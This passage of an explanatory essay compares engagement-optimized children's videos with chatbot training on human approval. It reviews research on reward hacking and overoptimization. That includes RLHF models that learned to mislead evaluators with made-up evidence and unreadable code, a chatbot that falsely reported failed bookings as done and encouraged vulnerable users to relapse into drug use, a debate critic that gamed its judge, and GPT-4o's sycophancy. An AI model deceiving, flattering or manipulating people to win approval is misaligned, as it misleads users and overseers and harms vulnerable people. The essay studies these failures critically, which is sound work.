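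A direct search can find stronger stimuli than a search on a model. Ponce and colleagues found that their evolved pictures drew stronger responses than pictures optimized on a model of the same kind of neuron. A search on a model is limited by the accuracy of the model's predictions, and it may find pictures whose predicted response is stronger than the real one. That would be reward hacking, with the model's prediction as the proxy and the real response as the goal.

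### Loops that include people

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to the human brain and to video, searching for two-second videos that would strongly activate a chosen brain region. Its program treats a prompt as a string of genes, each setting one property, such as the subject, lighting, camera movement or kind of event. A generator turns 20 prompts into videos, and a model trained on brain scans of people watching videos predicts the response to each. The program then combines and mutates the best 30% of the prompts to make new ones.

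In one test, the search had to start from a picture of two stacked plasticine discs and could change only what happened next. When the target was a brain region that responds to social interaction, the discs acquired face-like features and began to move together. Only a score guided the search, with no instruction to include faces or interaction. The result resembled a children's cartoon, though the generator had presumably been trained on plenty of animation. The predicted responses matched or exceeded strong responses to real videos, but Tang and colleagues say that brain scans still have to confirm them.

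Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, did test their pictures on people. They took 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and altered them to raise the prediction. Most became human faces with strong expressions, such as smiles with visible teeth. Six people, aged 32 on average, then viewed the altered pictures in a scanner, along with the 65 photographs with the highest predicted responses out of 72,000.

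The altered pictures produced a clearly stronger response than the originals but did not differ significantly from the best photographs (p = 0.87), so they fail the test of strength, at least in this small group. Photographs of expressive faces may already be close to the strongest stimulus for the amygdala. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a model fitted to each person might do better than the average model they used.

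A third project let people's responses steer the pictures as they watched. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to memorize a picture, then generated new ones using EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Over ten rounds, people rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the one they had memorized. In a separate task, the feedback came from participants' own ratings, from 0 to 1, of how happy each picture made them feel, and the average rose from 0.45 to 0.60. This task is closer to what a platform does, since the score comes from behaviour, but the rise alone doesn't rule out that people gave higher ratings as the task went on, regardless of the pictures.

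Researchers have also begun to pursue goals that would interest a media company. *From Seeing to Remembering* (2026) describes a system that uses predicted brain responses to make generated videos more memorable. For text, the closest example is still the Meta advertising model trained on clicks.

Chen's and Li's experiments evidently involved adults. The nearest work with children had a different purpose. Throm, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Real‐Time Neuroimaging With Machine Learning to Study Attention to Familiar Faces*, applied a closed loop to infants' EEG to study how individual babies respond to familiar and unfamiliar faces. The method, Bayesian optimization, uses the responses so far to choose the most informative face to show next. *Neuroadaptive Bayesian optimisation to study individual differences in infants’ engagement* explains that infants' attention spans are too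 short for researchers to show them a large set of stimuli. For the same reason, a laboratory could hardly run thousands of trials on one baby to find a superstimulus. A platform can instead spread the trials over millions of children.

### Steering what people choose

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for ways to change people's behaviour rather than their brain activity. They trained a neural network to imitate how people play a simple game, then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to push this imitation player towards a target. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

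In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if the choice earned a reward. The adversary's goal was to steer them toward one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. In the second, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. In the third, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with a partner. The invested amount tripled, and the adversary, playing the partner, decided how much to give back.

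| Game and the adversary's aim | People imitated | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares: make people choose one of them | 484 | 157 | 70% chose as intended, against an expected 50% |
| Rare shapes: cause mistakes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment: earn as much as possible | 232 | 209 | Earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |
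| Investment: make earnings equal | 232 | 155 | A smaller gap in earnings than with a partner who repaid at random |

The 70% in the table is the average share of choices that went to the target square. Dezfouli and colleagues did not program the adversary's strategy in either task. It reached 70% by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person never saw most of them. In the investment game, the greedy version repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and gave nothing back in the last round.

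These exploits also depended on the kind of player the adversary had trained against. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered the model of human players to the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human data. A trick that works on one kind of learner may therefore work poorly on another, and adults' responses may be a poor guide to what would hold a toddler's attention.

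Researchers have also found that pictures designed to fool machines have small effects on people. An *adversarial image* is a picture whose pixels have been slightly changed so that image-recognition software mistakes, say, an elephant for a clock. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different wrong answer. People could take as long as they liked to answer questions such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

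With the smallest change, two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, people made the same choice as the machine 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to design the changes made that choice 85.3% of the time. Averaged over four sizes of change, the bias in people was roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the experiment. With about 390 people in each experiment, this bias is too consistent to be chance, but people still recognized what the pictures showed, such as an omelette.

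Earlier claims that people and machines agree about such images had been criticized. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested whether the agreement depends on which answers people can choose from, and Veerabadran and colleagues cite its conclusion that the agreement is weak and varies with the images and the design. Their own experiments avoid some of this problem because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question. But the bias is in what a picture looks like, and making a video look 2% more cat-like would not make people watch it for longer.

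### From a neuron's firing to an hour of watching

The monkey and mouse experiments show that artificial pictures can drive a neuron harder than the best natural pictures the researchers could find, and that a search can find them without any understanding of why they work. Dezfouli's adversary shows that a search can also find ways to exploit behaviour. The claim about children's videos therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that a blind process couldn't find a superstimulus.

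But a neuron's firing is not a preference. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that one neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, and an animal presumably doesn't feel the same way about all three. The length of Ponce's sessions depended on how long the monkey was willing to keep its eyes still. If strongly activating one neuron were enough to hold the animal's attention, the monkeys should have taken longer to tire as the pictures improved, and nothing suggests that they did.

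Steering one choice is also very different from holding a child's attention for an hour. Dezfouli's players had agreed to finish a short task for money, so the adversary never had to stop them from leaving. A video has to compete with toys, hunger and a parent who wants the tablet back. Even if it reliably holds a child's attention for the first ten seconds, the child may stop watching once the effect wears off.

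A platform's data differ from laboratory data in speed, noise and bias. Ponce's search ran 250 rounds in one to three hours, or less than 45 seconds per round. If children's videos go through one round of recommendation and imitation a week, 250 rounds would take almost five years, though AI generators could shorten this.

Noise need not prevent a search from working, and the laboratory signals are noisy too. Li and colleagues excluded four of their ten participants from some analyses because of poor recordings, and their best model's predictions correlated at only 0.34 with the real EEG. A coarse signal can still guide a search. When Ponce and colleagues used the average firing across an array of up to 32 recording sites instead of one neuron, the responses still rose.

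A platform can also average over many viewers. Suppose children watch a video for four minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. Detecting that a second video holds them 10% longer, or 0.4 minutes, should take a standard error of the difference of about 0.2 minutes or less. With *n* showings of each video, the standard error is 5√(2/*n*), so *n* should be at least about 1,250, which a popular channel could reach in an afternoon.

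More viewers don't remove bias, though. In the monkey experiments, every picture appeared in the same place for the same length of time, so differences in firing came from the pictures. On a platform, autoplay or the previous video can add to a video's watch time. A million showings would give a very precise estimate of that advantage but wouldn't show where it came from.

The platform could fix much of this by randomly choosing which of two videos to offer next. YouTube's engineers have already used live tests to compare versions of the recommender. Watch time from a test that randomized videos would be a better measure of a video's hold on children than any neuron's firing rate, even though it includes minutes when nobody is looking.

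## AI models trained on human approval

Companies that build chatbots train them with a loop like the ones in the laboratory, with human approval as the signal. People compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. If children's videos matter to AI safety, it is mostly because optimizing them for engagement resembles this training.

### Learning a score from comparisons

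It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip but easy to recognize one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a way to train software on that kind of recognition. Their software, called the agent, controlled a simulated robot or played a video game, and training went like this:

1. The agent acts, and the system picks out pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
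2. A person watches both clips and chooses the better one, or calls it a tie.
3. A reward model, which gives every clip a score, adjusts its scores to predict the person's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's behaviour to raise the predicted score.
5. The agent produces new clips, and people compare some of those.

If the reward model gives clip A a total score of *r*ₐ and clip B a score of *r*ᵦ, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

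e^(*r*ₐ) / (e^(*r*ₐ) + e^(*r*ᵦ)).

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

The reward model saves a lot of human time. People took three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 judgments. The evaluator made these judgments in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

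The same announcement describes an exploit by a simulated robot hand. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Training favored positions that people approved of, so it could find this trick without a theory of human depth perception. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

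That fix was possible because everyone knew what grasping looks like. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has since become a standard way to train chatbots, whose answers can be wrong in ways that are much harder to make visible.

### How far a score can be pushed

A reward model is a proxy for the people whose choices it predicts, so training can raise its score without producing anything those people would like better. Measuring this directly would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels.

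They then optimized against the smaller reward models, in some experiments with *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes *n* responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger *n* means stronger optimization. To measure how far this moves the output from the starting model, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n* sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and they defined the distance *d* as its square root. The gold score followed

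*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *α* sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and *β* sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*, so the true reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and is back to zero at *d* = 10.

| Responses to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True reward |
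|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 2 × 10¹¹ | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

These values of *α* and *β* are only an illustration, and nobody could sample enough responses to reach the last row. Gao and colleagues sampled at most 60,000 responses and still saw gold scores rise and then fall, so with a real reward model the gold score can peak much earlier than in the table. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model predicted preferences barely better than chance.

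Ordinary noise in the proxy doesn't explain why the true reward falls. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves with the same variance, each extra point on the proxy still brings half a point of true reward on average. For the true reward to fall, the noise must have a different distribution, or the reward model must be systematically wrong about the responses it scores highest.

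Later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found overoptimization in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the number of comparisons, *M*, limits the gain. In their analysis, the best achievable gain grows roughly as *d* or √(log *M*), whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

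A platform with billions of viewing records is unlikely to be short of data. But in all these experiments, the judge that supplies the labels is right by definition, so the results measure errors in copying the judge and can't show what happens when the judge is wrong.

### More convincing, but not more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested that in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used RLHF to train two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs, and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

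Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, read the model's argument for one of two answers to a question and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

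| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar evaluations | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up choosing the wrong one of two options 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

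The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less in its arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluators' first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

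When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 *tokens* (words and word fragments) and might have done better with more time, but people who rate chatbots for a living or for fun also work quickly.

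Companies can also use an AI model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Google model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They then added a critic, which argued that each solution was wrong and earned whatever reward the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. When software checked the answers instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

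In early runs, the critic found its own exploit and won almost every argument by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also removed some useful explanation. They suspect that this kind of training leads players to game the judge by default, unless someone restricts them.

### Thumbs up

Paid raters follow instructions when they judge a chatbot's answers. Users can also rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and this feedback costs the company nothing. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on ratings of this kind, using other language models to play the users.

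In one setting, a user asked for a flight, but the chatbot's booking tool failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned an error. After training, the chatbot often said the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about wanting to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged them to do it.

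Most real people wouldn't reward that, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when that share was only 2%, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. The background text described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the result held without that description. An audit could easily miss such behaviour. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of these users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little change.

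Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify users who reward bad advice even when they are rare. It can't show how many real people would do so, because the simulated users gave feedback as instructed. Williams and colleagues point out that recommenders retrain on user feedback in much the same way. Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

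Five months later, OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company realised by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

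The update had added a reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of these changes, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that the model has been trained too far towards winning their approval. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when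 such trials look good.

### Do people want flattery?

Even a slight human preference for agreement would be enough for training to make agreement common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(*βr*), where *r* is its reward and *β* now stands for the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

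Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores every agreeing response one point higher than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^*β*. With *β* = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 40%. With *β* = 3, it rises to 83%. A video format that children watch for 10% longer spreads by the same arithmetic, but each week of copying multiplies the odds again.

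Real responses differ in many ways besides whether they agree with a user's false claim. Under weak optimization, agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough to raise it, even if corrections score better on average. This kind of training only amplifies existing behavior, so it couldn't increase agreement in a chatbot that never agreed with false claims, just as a recommender can't promote a video that nobody has uploaded. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

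Whether people prefer agreement depends on whom a company asks. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons. They took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more validating response and subtracted the share in which people chose the less validating one.

| Collection | Who compared the responses | Preference for validation, all claims | Preference for validation, invalid moral claims |
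|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. So people don't simply reward flattery, although visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly liked being told that their mistaken moral judgments were sound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of flattery other than human ratings. Putting a description of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

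Some sycophantic behaviour appears before any training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted more if the suggestion came from a professor. These models mostly kept their answers when a user objected. Every later version gave way more often, including those trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, so training on approval can't be the only cause.

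Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate flattery from an AI model they are using. They created several versions of one model by giving it different instructions, then had 200 people discuss policy questions with it and 198 use it to improve an email. In a separate test with repeated pushback, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

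However, they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. If flattery worked like a superstimulus, more flattery should have won more approval, at least up to a point. The ordinary version may already have been near that point, and with about 50 people per version in each study, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails.

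The evidence of harm is stronger when people ask for advice about their relationships. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

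### The two loops side by side

| | Children's videos | Chatbots trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A child, and sometimes a parent who picks or stops the video | Paid raters, users, and AI models in their place |
| Does the judge know? | The child doesn't | Paid raters do, but a user who presses a button may not |
| What the score measures | Taps and minutes watched | Choices between responses, and ratings |
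| What the search covers | Videos that somebody has uploaded | Anything the model might write |
| Speed | About a day for the recommender to update, perhaps a week for a producer to copy a video | Thousands of responses to one prompt, with no need to wait for a person |
| Who can notice an exploit | Parents and reporters who watch the video | Developers, testers and users who can check the answer |
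| Who bears the cost | The child | The user, and people affected by what the user does |

The biggest difference is that a rater makes a judgment, which can be mistaken, while a child just watches. The evaluators who approved of the robot hand were wrong about whether it was holding the object, and would presumably have changed their minds if they had seen it from the side. A toddler who watches a song for the tenth time hasn't claimed that the song is good, so there is no claim to correct. This makes reward hacking easier to prove for chatbots, because a rater's approval of a program can be checked against whether the program works.

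A user who gives a thumbs-up may have judged the answer carefully or may just have enjoyed it. The GPT-4o update, which used these ratings, is therefore a closer parallel to engagement optimization in children's video than training on paid comparisons is.

A company can train its raters, pay them for accuracy and warn them about flattery, which wouldn't work with two-year-old viewers. But training only helps raters judge work they can check. A parent who watches a cartoon for one minute can see whether a dentist is torturing Peppa Pig, while a programmer may study a program for ten minutes and still not know whether it works. Checking programs will also get harder as models are used for harder work, while checking cartoons will stay as easy as it is now.

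Chatbot training also tends to optimize for the scores of a reward model, which predicts human judgments. If the reward model stays fixed, it can give high scores to responses that no person would like, because nobody looks at them during training. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new human comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. YouTube constantly collects new viewing data, so if its software wrongly predicts that children will watch a video, the error soon becomes apparent. Bots aside, an exploit can last on YouTube only if people watch the video. New data doesn't correct that kind of exploit, because it shows that people are still watching.

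The harm also falls on different people. OpenAI withdrew its update within days. The change had been sudden and had reached hundreds of millions of people, most of whom could describe what was wrong. The first mass removals of Elsagate videos came more than a year after the costumed skits became popular, and the viewers were too young to complain. Chatbot users are less likely to notice harm to someone else. A person who is told they were right in a quarrel may leave satisfied and never apologize to the other person.

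### Why the comparison might be useful

In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, selection makes undesirable behaviour more common whenever that behaviour is overrepresented among high-scoring outputs. The argument also applies to children's videos, because it doesn't require the optimizer to be a neural network or anyone to want the result.

Laboratory studies of reward hacking usually involve a simplified task, so a sceptic can argue that the researchers built in the flaw. That objection doesn't apply to YouTube, which wasn't built to show that proxies fail. It has run for years with real money and real viewers, and its producers adapted to each change in the rules. It also gives AI companies reason to be wary of averages, because harm that affects a small share of viewing can be large in total and hard to see in overall figures. The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users would have looked fine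 in such figures too.

The two cases are also becoming more alike. AI companies now collect ratings and usage data from the public, as video platforms do, and Meta has already trained a language model on clicks. Someone who knew how YouTube's thumbnails had developed might have guessed that rewarding a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings would produce flattery, and that trials with users would show good results.

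The strength of this comparison depends on the evidence about the videos, which is uneven. There is good evidence that Elsagate producers exploited search, recommendation and parents' trust in brands, but little that disturbing content held children's attention better than harmless content did. The history of children's video therefore supports a warning about relying on scores that nobody checks better than it supports one about irresistible stimuli.

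### Why it might mislead

The simplest objection is that YouTube got what it wanted. It sells advertising, so it rewarded minutes of viewing, and viewing increased. If reward hacking requires a gap between a score and the purpose of whoever set it, this case doesn't qualify. Children may have lost out, but so do a candy company's customers, and people don't usually call that a failure to control a machine. A recommender that did exactly what its owner wanted could have led to the same videos. On this view, the remedy is to change the owner's incentives, and research on aligning AI has little to add.

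That is mostly right about ordinary nursery rhymes and surprise egg videos. It is less convincing for exploits that also hurt the platform, such as misleading thumbnails and the Elsagate videos.

The producers also complicate the comparison because they were people with motives. The couple who ordered superhero costumes after seeing the view counts knew what they were doing and why. They had ideas about what children like, they could feel ashamed, and YouTube could threaten their income. No such person planned what the robot hand did. If the YouTube videos depended heavily on human understanding, their history is weaker evidence of what blind optimization can find. This objection weakens as software takes over making the videos.

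Finally, no model in this case pursued a goal. Many of the most serious worries about AI concern systems that plan ahead and might resist correction. YouTube's software predicted what people would watch. The version that counted several hours of later viewing as a reward came a little closer to planning, but it still only chose which videos to suggest. This case therefore can't show whether an advanced AI system will have goals of its own.

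The chatbot experiments offer some evidence on that question but don't settle it. Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbot write out its reasoning privately, and it often justified manipulating vulnerable users as being for their own good. They warn that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers.

Using Elsagate as a guide could also make people too confident. Adults could see what was wrong with the videos once they watched them, and reporters, parents and advertisers then forced YouTube to act. Faults in a program are harder to see. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment knew that some programs were wrong, were paid to find them and could run any test they liked, but they still approved nearly half of the wrong programs the AI model wrote after training.

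## Changing what the platform rewards

Even if children's videos went wrong because YouTube profits from minutes of viewing, changing its incentives may not be enough. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its viewers happy and finds that it can still make them worse off, because it infers what people want from what they watch. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it, without knowing whether the guest loved the chips or hoped someone would take the bowl away.

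### A viewer in two minds

In the model, each viewer has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the video on the screen, and a considered side, which looks ahead and whose preferences count as the viewer's real ones. A video is worth *v* to the considered side while its interest lasts, and the same time spent on something else would be worth *W*. After each video, the considered side still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the viewer would like to leave, but after each video there is a probability *p* that the impulsive side starts another. On average,

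videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5. The viewer wants two videos on average and gains 2 from each, but loses 1 on every video after that.

| Chance that impulse starts another video (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
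| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0, because the viewer stays away |

A platform that made its videos harder to stop watching would see viewing triple and then suddenly collapse as people quit. A platform could also triple viewing by making videos that stay interesting for longer. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 5/6, the viewer again watches six videos, but the net benefit is 12. The platform can't tell from the length of a session which of these has happened.

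The bottom row holds only if the considered side can refuse to open the app. A toddler can't be relied on to do that, so a parent has to. If nobody does, *p* = 0.9 leads to 11 videos and a net benefit of −5.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate these numbers for a real platform, but they suggest ways a platform could find out which kind of content it has. It could survey viewers to see whether longer sessions leave them happier, or introduce autoplay and see which kinds of video gain the most viewing, since people probably watch those on impulse. The autoplay test would suit children's videos because nobody has to answer a question. YouTube could turn autoplay off in randomly chosen sessions and see which formats lose the most minutes, although a toddler who can't work the menu would also miss some videos they wanted.

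### Asking viewers what they want

Most evidence on scores other than engagement comes from adults. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected what people from seven large platforms had learned about such scores. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who were slightly more active after a month but less active after two years.

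Platforms usually test a change for only a week or two before launching it, so they could easily reject one that would help them in the long run. But these results show only that better content can keep people coming back, not that it does them good. Even large changes to ranking rarely shift general well-being by more than 0.05 standard deviations, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Surveys measure satisfaction more directly. They are also harder to game than buttons, because the platform chooses at random who gets asked, while a producer can urge every viewer to click "like". But few people answer, so platforms such as YouTube train software to predict what everyone else would have said. Another platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. With that correlation, a video whose predicted satisfaction is two standard deviations above average would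 actually be only about 0.4 standard deviations above. The software does the same job as the reward model in chatbot training, so a recommender that relies on it too heavily could overoptimize it.

The wording of survey questions also matters. People rarely give less than 4 on a five-point scale, so one YouTube survey used mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also experiment with the wording until it finds an innocent-sounding question whose answers justify what it already wanted to do. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

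In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested what would happen if a platform ranked by what people say they want. They asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets chosen by the engagement ranking were much angrier than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations). Users liked them only slightly more overall (by 0.06) and liked the political ones less (by 0.18).

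The researchers then picked the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less hostile. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own political side but about as many on the other side as before, so people's considered preferences can have faults too. Milli and colleagues only simulated this ranking, using about 20 tweets per person, so they couldn't test how writers would respond if Twitter adopted it.

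### YouTube's quality principles

Since toddlers can't say what they want on reflection, YouTube also judges the videos themselves. Its *Best practices for kids & family content* tells producers that good children's videos encourage qualities like kindness, curiosity and imagination. YouTube recommends high-quality "made for kids" videos more, and uses the same principles to decide which videos to pay for and which to allow in the YouTube Kids app.

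The list of low-quality features covers many of the exploits seen in earlier years. It includes keyword stuffing, unboxing videos that push products, strange uses of children's characters, jumbled stories, and lessons that teach colours or numbers incorrectly.

Unlike watch time, this score doesn't automatically rise when a child keeps watching. But producers can aim at a published list of principles. Someone making AI videos could ask for a story with a beginning, a middle, an end and a character who brushes his teeth. The result might well be better than a horse with arms, but it could equally be a dull story that meets every principle and teaches nothing. The principles are another proxy for learning unless somebody tests what children learn, as the makers of *Sesame Street* did.

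### What parents can check

A parent can act as the judge by approving or blocking channels. This works well for faults that are obvious within a minute, such as violence, advertising or a song that teaches the wrong traffic rule. Parents can also see things that no platform records, such as whether a child acts out a story afterwards or screams when the tablet is taken away. They will find it much harder to tell whether one counting song teaches less than another.

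The paediatrician Jenny Radesky said at Brookings that some parents tell her they have given up on YouTube entirely. Others use it only to find programmes they loved as children, such as *Little Bear*, which she thinks makes them more likely to watch with their own children. Parents can block channels in YouTube Kids or a supervised account, but they tell her it's a lot of work.

Approving each video is harder for parents when a channel releases thousands a month. Approving the whole channel is quicker, but the approval then covers videos that don't exist yet. A producer could win parents' trust with careful videos and later switch to cheaply made ones.

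Parents aren't neutral judges either. Radesky says many use YouTube to keep children occupied while they work or cook, and videos that hold a child's attention work best for that. Rewarding parents' approval may therefore partly reward the same thing as rewarding watch time. None of these sources measured how closely parents' approval matches a video's benefit to children. A study could ask parents to rate videos, then randomly assign children to watch them and test what the children learn from each one.

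Remedies that rely on parents' effort may also be least helpful to the families whose children watch the most. Radesky's research found that children from lower-income families and those without good childcare watch YouTube more regularly and for longer. In an analysis her team had not yet published as of July 2026, the quality of what children watched was lowest in Black families, slightly higher in Hispanic families and highest in white families. She attributes this largely to what the recommender offers and doesn't blame the parents.

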